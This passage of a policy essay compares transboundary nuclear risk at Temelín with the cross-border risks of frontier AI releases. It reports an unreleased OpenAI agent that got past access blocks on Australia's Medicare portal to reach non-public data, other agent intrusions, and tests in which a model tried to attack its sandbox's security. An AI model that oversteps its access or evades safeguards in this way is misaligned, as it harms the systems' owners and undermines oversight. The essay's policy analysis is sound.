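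Using only Czech tolerance for risk would make the farmer bear a risk that other people accepted for him, while using only Austrian tolerance would probably rule out nuclear power in the Czech Republic. A fairer test might be how Austria treats comparable dangers, such as large dams and chemical works. If Austrian authorities accept a certain chance that a dam will fail and kill 100 people, the farmer could ask for at least equal protection from Temelín, but could not demand zero risk merely because the source is nuclear. The comparison would have to count lost land as well as deaths, since a nuclear accident can contaminate farmland for decades and a burst dam usually does not.

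### Wolf's four ways to decide

Wolf treats the three positions in the Temelín case as "modes of governance", or ways of settling such a dispute, and adds a fourth. He judges each by how well it respects what citizens want and how well it solves the problem.

| Mode | Who decides | What it would have meant at Temelín | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateralism | The exposed state, by its own standard | A court in Linz orders ČEZ to meet Austrian requirements | It ignores Czech interests |
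| Hierarchical supranationalism | EU institutions, by a common standard | Austria must accept the plant if it meets Euratom rules | It overrides most Austrians and relies on rules that governments have kept weak |
| Deliberative nationalism | A national court that weighs both countries' interests | The Linz court weighs Czech benefits against Austrian risks, as Advocate General Maduro proposed | The other country may not trust the result |
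| Deliberative supranationalism | The member states together, by agreement | The EU Council works out a compromise that binds both countries | It needs goodwill that neither side had shown |

Wolf prefers the last of these in theory. For it to work, other member states would have to treat the dispute as a European problem, and both countries would have to want a compromise. They should avoid majority votes, and EU institutions would have to stay neutral and enforce the result. The 2001 Brussels agreement came fairly close. The Commission helped negotiate it and both governments made concessions, but no EU court could enforce it.

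When EU law favours one side, that side has little reason to compromise. Wolf therefore imagines a rule under which both sides would lose something if they failed to agree. Without a deal, the Czech Republic could not rely on EU law to sell nuclear electricity to other member states. Austria could not use EU law to impose its technical standards on Czech plants unless it accepted that it had no right to impose its nuclear ban on them.

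Wolf's proposal correctly identifies the incentive problem, but the two penalties are unequal. The Czech side could lose real export income, while Austria would lose a legal option that has never worked against Temelín. The threat might also fail to change the plant, as Lithuania found when it stopped buying electricity from Belarus and the Ostrovets reactors kept running.

Christian Joerges, a legal scholar quoted by Wolf, says that France has no right to expose Germans to nuclear risk and Germany has no right to impose its energy policy on the rest of Europe. These claims conflict when a French reactor is near the border, because running it exposes some Germans to risk, while giving Germany the power to stop it lets Germany impose its policy. The only way to respect both claims is to agree how much risk is too small to justify stopping the plant.

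### Should a neighbour have a veto?

The appeal of a veto comes from consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission even for an operation that will probably help, and the farmer could ask why a foreign government needs no such permission to endanger him. But Czechs who live beside the cooling towers have no individual veto, because few public works would go ahead if everyone they put at risk could stop them. Giving foreigners a veto would treat them better than the people most at risk.

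A national veto would let one state set another's energy policy, even if it may seem more reasonable than a personal veto. If Austria had a veto over Temelín, Germany, Slovakia and Poland could claim the same right, and the most cautious government would then decide for all of them. Supporters could reply that a neighbour can trade its consent for a safer plant. Austria's power to delay Czech accession to the EU produced concessions that years of consultation have not. But a government whose constitution forbids nuclear power might find it politically impossible to consent, whatever it was offered, and a less principled one could use the veto to win something unrelated to safety.

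Refusing nuclear power affects other countries too. Austria never started its reactor at Zwentendorf and built a coal-fired power station nearby, at Dürnrohr, whose smoke and carbon dioxide crossed the border. If Austrians may vote on Temelín because it could affect them, Czechs could ask for a vote on what Austria burns instead. An opponent of nuclear power can fairly answer that declining to build a reactor does not itself harm anyone and that Czechs should object to the coal, but this answer works only if a cleaner source takes the reactor's place.

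Critics also point out that Austria trades electricity with countries that run reactors. This is a good argument against Austria demanding that its neighbours abandon nuclear power while it still benefits from their electricity. It is a weaker argument against demanding better valves or a stronger containment, because buying a product does not mean accepting every risk of its production. The farmer also cannot choose which power station supplies his electricity.

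A broader objection is that almost every policy affects someone abroad. A rise in American interest rates can cost jobs in Mexico, and European farm subsidies can reduce the income of African growers. If each effect created a veto, governments could do very little. Even Goodin (2011), who in *Democratically Binding* would ideally put no limit on who may vote, accepts limits on what people vote about. A nuclear accident differs from most economic effects because it can endanger life and make homes uninhabitable, and its victims cannot easily protect themselves. Those features justify stronger duties towards a reactor's neighbours than towards foreign competitors, but they don't justify a veto over a very small risk.

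### Remedies short of a vote

Weaker rights can also be a step towards stronger ones. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, notes that Britain developed limits on arbitrary rule and ways of holding the sovereign accountable before the Reform Acts widened the right to vote in the nineteenth century. Neighbours of a reactor might also begin with weaker rights of this kind.

One such step would be a duty to give people abroad reasons for the licence itself. The Espoo Convention already requires a reasoned decision after the environmental assessment, but the most detailed safety review comes later. When SÚJB licenses a reactor, it could publish its answers to the main foreign objections, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. This would take little effort, and the Czech authorities would still make the decision. They would not have to change their minds, but a regulator that has to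 explain a weak argument in public may improve it.

Counting foreign harm equally would go further, because it could change what an operator has to install. Suppose an improvement would halve flexRISK's estimated frequency of a large release at Temelín, and both reactors have 30 years left. The improvement would reduce the chance of such a release over that period by about 1 in 2,400. If an accident would cause €100 billion of damage in the Czech Republic, the improvement is worth about €42 million to Czechs. If there is also a 25% chance that unfavourable weather would lead to €100 billion of damage in Austria, the improvement is worth another €10 million or so to Austrians. An improvement that costs €45 million therefore passes the test only if the analysts count the damage in both countries.

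The figures are invented apart from flexRISK's estimates, but they show that giving people abroad equal weight matters mainly for improvements that are already close to worthwhile. It would matter more at a plant on a border. Whatever the size of the effect, a calculation that counts a death in Linz for less than one in České Budějovice, the nearest large Czech city to the plant, is hard to defend.

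Compensation after an accident cannot restore a life, and existing liability caps mean that victims might receive very little. Some economists would prefer to pay people in advance for bearing the risk. The earlier estimate put Austria's expected loss from Temelín at €700,000 a year, using flexRISK's accident frequency, so each Austrian would receive about eight cents a year. Few would consider that a fair price for a risk they had refused, although it might be roughly correct as insurance. Requiring full liability for damage abroad would do more to prevent an accident.

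A joint regulator would come closest to sharing the decision. Austrian and Czech experts, perhaps with a chair from a third country, could decide whether a plant near the border has adequate protection against severe accidents, while each government remained free to choose or reject nuclear power. Stilz suggests a similar commission for Peru and Bolivia, but this one would give the neighbour a binding say. It would need a way to break ties and clear rules on who answers for a mistake. It would also be difficult for Austria, because its experts would sometimes have to certify that a reactor near its border was safe enough to run.

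## Does releasing a frontier AI model raise the same problem?

A frontier AI model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, can harm people in countries that had no part in the decision to build or release it. Austria objects to Temelín on the same grounds. In one respect outsiders are worse off with AI, because the developer usually decides for itself how much risk is acceptable and needs no public licence. Foreign governments can keep a model off their markets, while Austria has no comparable power over Temelín. But a market ban does not protect them from a model its developer is still testing, as Australia discovered in 2026.

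### Who decided to release GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had placed it at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's own rules, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level.

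OpenAI wrote the threshold, assessed the model against it, and judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It then decided to release the model, initially restricting the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. The nuclear equivalent would be ČEZ writing the Atomic Act and issuing its own licence.

OpenAI took the decision seriously. It paused some training for two weeks, held back larger training runs for longer, and trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests more often. In tests that used tricks to get round the model's rules, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also warned the public early. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level, a conclusion it had reached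 the night before. But OpenAI gave that warning because it thought transparency was important, and a less careful developer could have kept quiet.

No foreign authority had to agree to Astra's release. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models with their developers' consent, examined a version of the model beforehand but had no power to delay the launch.

OpenAI also tested whether its models would exceed their instructions. In a simulated environment, without the usual cyber safeguards, it gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI designed and ran the test, so a foreign government cannot fully check the result from the published figures alone. Austrian experts had the same difficulty with Temelín's steam valves, because the companies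 kept the detailed test data confidential.

### An OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) opened non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was still evaluating the model and had not released it. The agent's task was to research public spending on medicine. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare site. When that site also blocked some of its requests, the agent found a way past the blocks.

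The direct harm was small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records. Researchers and academics normally use the site, an old system separate from Medicare's main one.

OpenAI did not notice the breach when it happened. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and the company then searched billions of past test and training runs for similar behaviour. The search uncovered the Medicare breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that the Australian government gave parliament in November:

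| Australian date, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, early morning | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September | Australian staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

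Australia therefore waited 12 weeks for a warning. Even the secretive Soviet government acknowledged the Chernobyl accident in less than three days. The comparison favours the Soviet government, because a reactor fire is impossible to miss, while OpenAI was unaware of the breach for eight of the 12 weeks and spent the other four investigating. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand the facts first and should have told Australia sooner. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* also reports his explanation that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the Australian deputy prime minister about a week before the government was formally told.

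The Australian side was slow too. The news took nine days to get from the inbox to the prime minister's office, and officials had initially marked the incident as "low" impact.

Australia might never have found out about the breach, which is more worrying for other countries. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed at the hearing that it "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. In 1986 a Swedish nuclear plant detected Chernobyl's fallout before Moscow announced anything, and in 2017 monitoring stations detected a ruthenium cloud despite Russian denials. No comparable network detects AI agents, and although a government has its own computer logs, someone must know what to look for in them.

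By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five Australian federal and state websites. It had also informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended. Anthropic, a competitor, told the inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian case.

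### What Australia decided to do

*From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) records that Parliament set up its committee on AI on 20 August, so the inquiry began before the government knew about the breach. In a letter of 12 October, the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that the committee also wanted companies to let security agencies see new models early, as a condition of training them in Australia.

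Government agencies had carried out a separate "rapid review" of the breach. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 of its recommendations but did not release the review. He announced an AI safety regulator with power to impose significant penalties. Companies would have to allow independent checks of their models and report incidents rapidly.

The recommendations are weaker than the announcement. The government should "consider" a mandatory reporting system with deadlines, according to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). It should also look at ways to protect companies that report near misses. Legislation will not reach parliament before 2027.

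The committee's final report followed, with 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary dated 2 December, stresses that none of them changes the law by itself. The committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. Companies that train their models abroad could meet this requirement through a network of government AI safety institutes.

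Under that last proposal, Australia would rely on checks made in the country where the developer works, much as Austria had to after the European Court of Justice's 2009 ruling on Temelín. But Australia would be choosing to rely on them, and could presumably stop if they proved inadequate.

OpenAI is unlikely to face any penalty for the Medicare breach. The federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

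### Do the nuclear devices exist for AI?

Neighbours of nuclear plants rely on several legal devices, none of them very strong. Late in 2026, AI had partial versions of most of them:

| Device | Nearest AI rule or body | Binding? | What a foreign state still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | EU AI Act; California's 2025 law on frontier AI; US–China incident channel | The two laws are | A right to hear from the developer or its government |
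| Prior consultation | Testing by government institutes | No | Notice before release and a reasoned reply |
| Common standards and inspection | EU AI Act; White House accord | Only the Act | A standard that applies in every country with a frontier developer |
| Liability | National law; new EU rules on defective products | Yes | Guaranteed funds, and cover for harm by unreleased models |
| Control of market access | EU AI Act; national bans | Yes | Any control over a model that never enters its market |

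### Telling the country where the harm occurs

The nuclear rule on early notification directs the warning to the states that an accident may affect. The EU AI Act instead requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities in the EU. California's law, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's similar law, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

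None of these laws would have clearly required OpenAI to warn Australia. California's definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and the EU's concerns serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. A quiet intrusion into a statistics website does not fit either definition well. Even if it did, the report would have gone to Californian or EU officials, who would then have had to decide whether to tell the Australian government.

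In September 2026 the US government also announced a channel with China for AI incidents. The channel could matter greatly in a crisis between the two countries, which have the strongest AI industries, but it gives other countries no rights.

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Both acknowledged that they currently decide whether to notify. OpenAI now says it notifies the affected party at once, even if it does not fully understand what happened. It told New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours.

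A duty to report could backfire if companies feared punishment for what they disclosed. They might search their records less thoroughly to avoid finding anything they would have to report. The Australian committee would stop regulators from basing penalties on information that companies had to hand over, but leave them free to investigate independently. This protection seems sensible for near misses and small breaches like the Medicare one. It would be harder to defend after a serious attack, when the developer's own report might be the best evidence of what it knew.

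### A say before release

The Espoo Convention gives a neighbouring state notice of a project, a chance to comment on its assessment and a reasoned reply. No AI law gives a foreign government or its people any of these before a developer releases a model. Under the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which opened for signature in 2024, states should consider, where appropriate, the views of people whose rights an AI system may affect, but the treaty has no procedure for consulting another state.

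AI developers publish something like an environmental impact assessment (EIA), called a "system card", which describes what a model can do, how it was tested and what safeguards it has. The developer writes the card, just as the applicant writes an EIA. But OpenAI promised Astra's system card for the day of the launch, so outsiders could read it only after the company had decided to release the model, whereas the Espoo Convention requires the assessment before the decision.

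The main objection to anything like Espoo would be the time it takes. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it began to suspect that the model was Critical. The International Law Commission's articles on hazardous activities allow a neighbouring state up to six months just to reply to a notice. In that time competitors might release several models, and hospitals and banks would go without a tool that finds security flaws before criminals do. Confidentiality is another problem, because a detailed account of what a model can attack is useful to attackers.

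A shorter procedure could meet most of these objections. A developer that suspects a model has reached the highest risk level on the developer's own scale could give the government institutes in the international network three or four weeks to test it, then publish a reply to their main findings before release. The developer or its home state would still decide whether to release the model. In Astra's case, the institutes could have repeated OpenAI's test of whether the model exceeds its instructions, and the company would have had to respond publicly to any different result. However, the institutes would represent only governments, and most countries do not have an institute.

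### Standards and inspection

Since August 2025 the EU AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and may fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Commission can also demand access to a model and evaluate it. Euratom has less power over reactors in member states, since it does not inspect them for operating safety or fine their operators.

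However, the Act sets no maximum risk. Developers must define their own risk levels and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. California likewise requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks but doesn't prescribe how strict they should be. Two companies could therefore set different thresholds and both comply. AI companies often decide for themselves how safe their models must be, a decision that each state makes for its reactors.

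The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 provides for internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor's report could still help a foreign government by revealing problems the developer would not have announced.

Australia's plan to place evaluators inside the companies would go furthest. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to do the job, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Recruiting them would be hard because many of the people who understand frontier models work for the few companies that build them, whereas engineers who understand reactors work for regulators, universities and rival operators in dozens of countries. Evaluators who hope to be hired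 by a company also have a reason not to criticise it.

### Who would pay?

Nuclear operators are liable without proof of fault, up to a cap, and the conventions require them to have insurance or other financial security. AI developers generally have no cap on their liability and no duty to insure. People harmed by a model depend on ordinary national law, which usually requires proof that the developer was careless.

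The EU has changed this for some victims. Under product liability rules that apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, software counts as a product, and individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data without proving fault. Businesses and governments cannot use these rules. The rules cover only products on the market, so they would not help someone harmed by a model in testing. The Commission had proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

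Criminal law has a different gap, because convicting someone of breaking into a computer normally requires showing that they knew the access was unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have known what the agent was doing. Tony Burke, the Australian home affairs minister, said companies should never be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The rapid review therefore suggested an offence of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. This resembles the due diligence expected of states under international law, but the duty would fall directly on the developer.

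Scholars disagree about which penalty would work. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argued in 2024 that developers should be strictly liable and that courts should add punitive damages after smaller accidents. A catastrophe could bankrupt any company, so he thinks courts can make a developer pay for that risk only before the catastrophe happens. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told the Guardian that AI companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough", and he wants the people in charge to face criminal liability.

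Weil's argument applies equally well to reactors, because their liability caps leave most of the damage from a severe accident uncompensated. The argument is harder to put into practice across a border. An Australian court could award damages against OpenAI and collect them from its Australian business. But American courts traditionally refuse to enforce foreign penalties, so anything beyond what that business could pay might be uncollectable.

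### Refusing the product

A government can block a chatbot in its own country, which Austria cannot do with fallout from a Czech reactor. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority forced OpenAI to suspend ChatGPT there. The service returned after about a month, once the company had added privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data and an age check. Austria got comparable attention from the Czech government only after road blockades and a threat to EU enlargement.

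The Commission now has a stronger version of this power. Under the AI Act it can restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. A company that wants to sell to the EU's 450 million people therefore has a reason to satisfy European rules even if it trains its models in California. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed extending the method worldwide. An international body would certify countries whose AI rules met a common standard, and member states would refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries.

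Controlling market access has limits. In the Medicare case, Australia could not have refused the agent because OpenAI was not offering it to anyone. A ban also does little against criminals who use a model from another country, or against a model whose developer publishes the full system for download, because no government can recall copies from thousands of private computers.

Lithuania gave up little when it stopped buying electricity from Belarus, because it could buy the same thing elsewhere. A country that excluded the strongest AI model would lose more, because its security teams would have weaker tools while attackers abroad used the best ones. Small countries may not have the choice, since the Australian committee heard that export controls and suppliers' decisions can cut off access to AI, including AI from close allies.

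### Danger before release

Nuclear licensing follows the physical danger fairly closely. An unfuelled reactor cannot release fission products, so the Czech Republic requires a separate licence to load the fuel. AI has no such clear point at which the danger begins. OpenAI says that a model might take harmful actions on its own during internal development as well as after release, and the Medicare agent was internal.

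A public licence for releasing models, which some people have proposed, would therefore come too late for this danger. A closer equivalent to the fuel-loading licence would be permission to let a powerful unreleased agent use the internet. OpenAI has introduced something similar for itself. It now monitors training in real time, and an alarm sounds if a model uses the internet in a way it should not.

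The law is only beginning to cover this stage. The EU AI Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, although in its guidance the Commission expects developers of the most powerful models to assess serious risks from the start of training. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. A foreign government would not learn from either arrangement which companies are testing agents on the open internet, or when.

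In another respect, AI is easier to control than a reactor. A developer that runs a model only on its own computers can switch it off or change its behaviour for every user within hours, whereas a reactor built to a weak design may run for 60 years.

### A risk without distance or frequency

Nuclear risk falls with distance, so Tyrol is safer than Lower Austria and Portugal is safer than either. An AI agent can reach any country with an internet connection, which puts all of them in the position of a neighbouring state. Sydney is about 12,000 km from OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and the distance did not protect it. The hard question under Espoo of where to stop sending notices would not arise, because a developer would have to notify every country or none.

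Exposure still varies, but it depends on how old a country's software is and how many security staff it has, rather than on its location. The Medicare portal, for example, was a legacy system, and after the breach the responsible minister asked officials to move its data to a safer platform. An exposed country can therefore do much of the protecting itself, whereas Austrian farmers cannot make their soil resistant to caesium. This weakens the case for a say over release but does not remove it, because defenders need time. Burke said the interval between someone finding a flaw and someone exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours.

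The likelihood of harm is also much harder to estimate for an AI model. Nuclear analysts disagree widely about how often a large radioactive release will happen, but they agree on what they are counting and have decades of reactor operation to draw on. *Path to Astra* includes refusal rates and test results, but no estimate of how often the model would contribute to a serious attack.

One cannot derive such an estimate by multiplying failure rates, as engineers do for pipes and pumps. Suppose 8.5% of prohibited requests get past Astra's training, as in OpenAI's test, and a second filter misses one in ten of those. A single attempt then succeeds with probability 0.0085, or about once in 118 tries. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is

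1 − (1 − 0.0085)^100 ≈ 57%.

The second filter's miss rate is invented, and an attacker whose request succeeds must still carry out the attack. OpenAI might also block the account long before the hundredth attempt. But the example shows why an AI model's safeguards differ from a reactor's. Unlike a pipe failure, an attacker looks for the weakest safeguard and learns from each refusal, and a method that works once may work every time.

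Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, because no record of similar events or tested theory supports them. This is a fair criticism of any single number, but less clearly a reason to wait. The ICJ's view that scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay weighs against waiting, though the court was considering climate change, whose basic science is far better established.

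### Must the home state control its developers?

The duty to prevent harm across borders is stated in general terms, so a lawyer could try to apply it to AI. The United States would then have to take reasonable care to prevent AI companies on its territory from causing significant damage abroad. This argument faces several obstacles.

One difference between the two cases is the kind of harm. The International Law Commission's articles cover activities that risk significant harm through their physical consequences. The Medicare breach had negligible physical consequences. An attack that cut power to a hospital would come closer to the harm the articles cover. If a model helped someone spread a disease, the consequences would be physical, but they would depend on a criminal's decision, which has no equivalent in a reactor accident.

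Lawyers have already had this argument about computer attacks. Antonio Coco and Talita de Souza Dias argued in 2021 that several existing duties together already require states to take care to prevent harm online. The British government took the opposite view that year, saying that state practice had not yet established a specific customary duty of this kind in cyberspace. A state that accepted the broader view would take on responsibility for many private companies, so governments with large technology industries have reason to prefer the British position.

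The requirement of knowledge is another obstacle. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which concerned mines that had damaged British warships off Albania, the ICJ held that a state must not *knowingly* let others use its territory against the rights of another state. A government that asks its AI companies for no reports can truthfully say that it knew nothing. The modern standard of due diligence deals with this problem better, because it requires a state to seek the information it needs. Australia's best legal argument would therefore be that the United States has no national system for finding out about such breaches and passing on warnings.

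Australia could not take this argument to the ICJ without American consent, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s. The Pulp Mills case suggests that even if Australia won, the court would declare a breach but would not order the United States to stop.

### Whose agreement would count?

The principle that everyone affected should have a say gives a clearer answer for AI than for reactors. Goodin's worry about equal votes in a body with a single task matters less for AI, because the stakes in a very powerful model are spread much more evenly across the world than those in Temelín. The benefits also cross borders more easily. An Australian can use the same model as a Californian, while only part of Temelín's benefit reaches Austria. But the profits and the strategic advantage remain largely with the developer and its country.

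Stilz's objection to joint votes still applies, because the world's population is not yet a group that its members accept as their own. If three billion people in Asia voted to release a model, Australians who feared it would hardly feel they had consented. In an August 2026 JWS Research survey, taken before the news of the breach, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, The Straits Times, 2026).

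Signatories of a public appeal in October 2025, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made a limited version of the affected-interests argument. They called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was scientific agreement that it could be done safely and "strong public buy-in". They were concerned with systems that would greatly surpass people at nearly all mental tasks, not with releases like Astra. The appeal also doesn't specify whose public has to agree. If American support is enough, Australians are in the same position as the farmer at Temelín, and if every country's support is necessary, each has a veto.

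Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the premise. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI's effects to spread slowly and would put most of the protection where people use it or could suffer from its misuse, for instance in better computer security. On that view, a foreign government needs good defences much more than a say over release. The Medicare case partly supports this view, because a newer portal might have kept the agent out. But it also shows a limit to relying on defences, because nobody in Australia knew there was anything to defend against until the developer sent an email.

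The strongest states might act without being granted a say. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a major power would sabotage a rival's AI project if it feared the rival was about to gain lasting dominance, and that this threat could deter both sides from racing ahead. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned whether such a balance would be stable. Even if it were, it would work only for governments able to carry out the threat. Australia, which learned by email after 12 weeks that an agent had been inside its own website, would depend on what the larger powers agreed.
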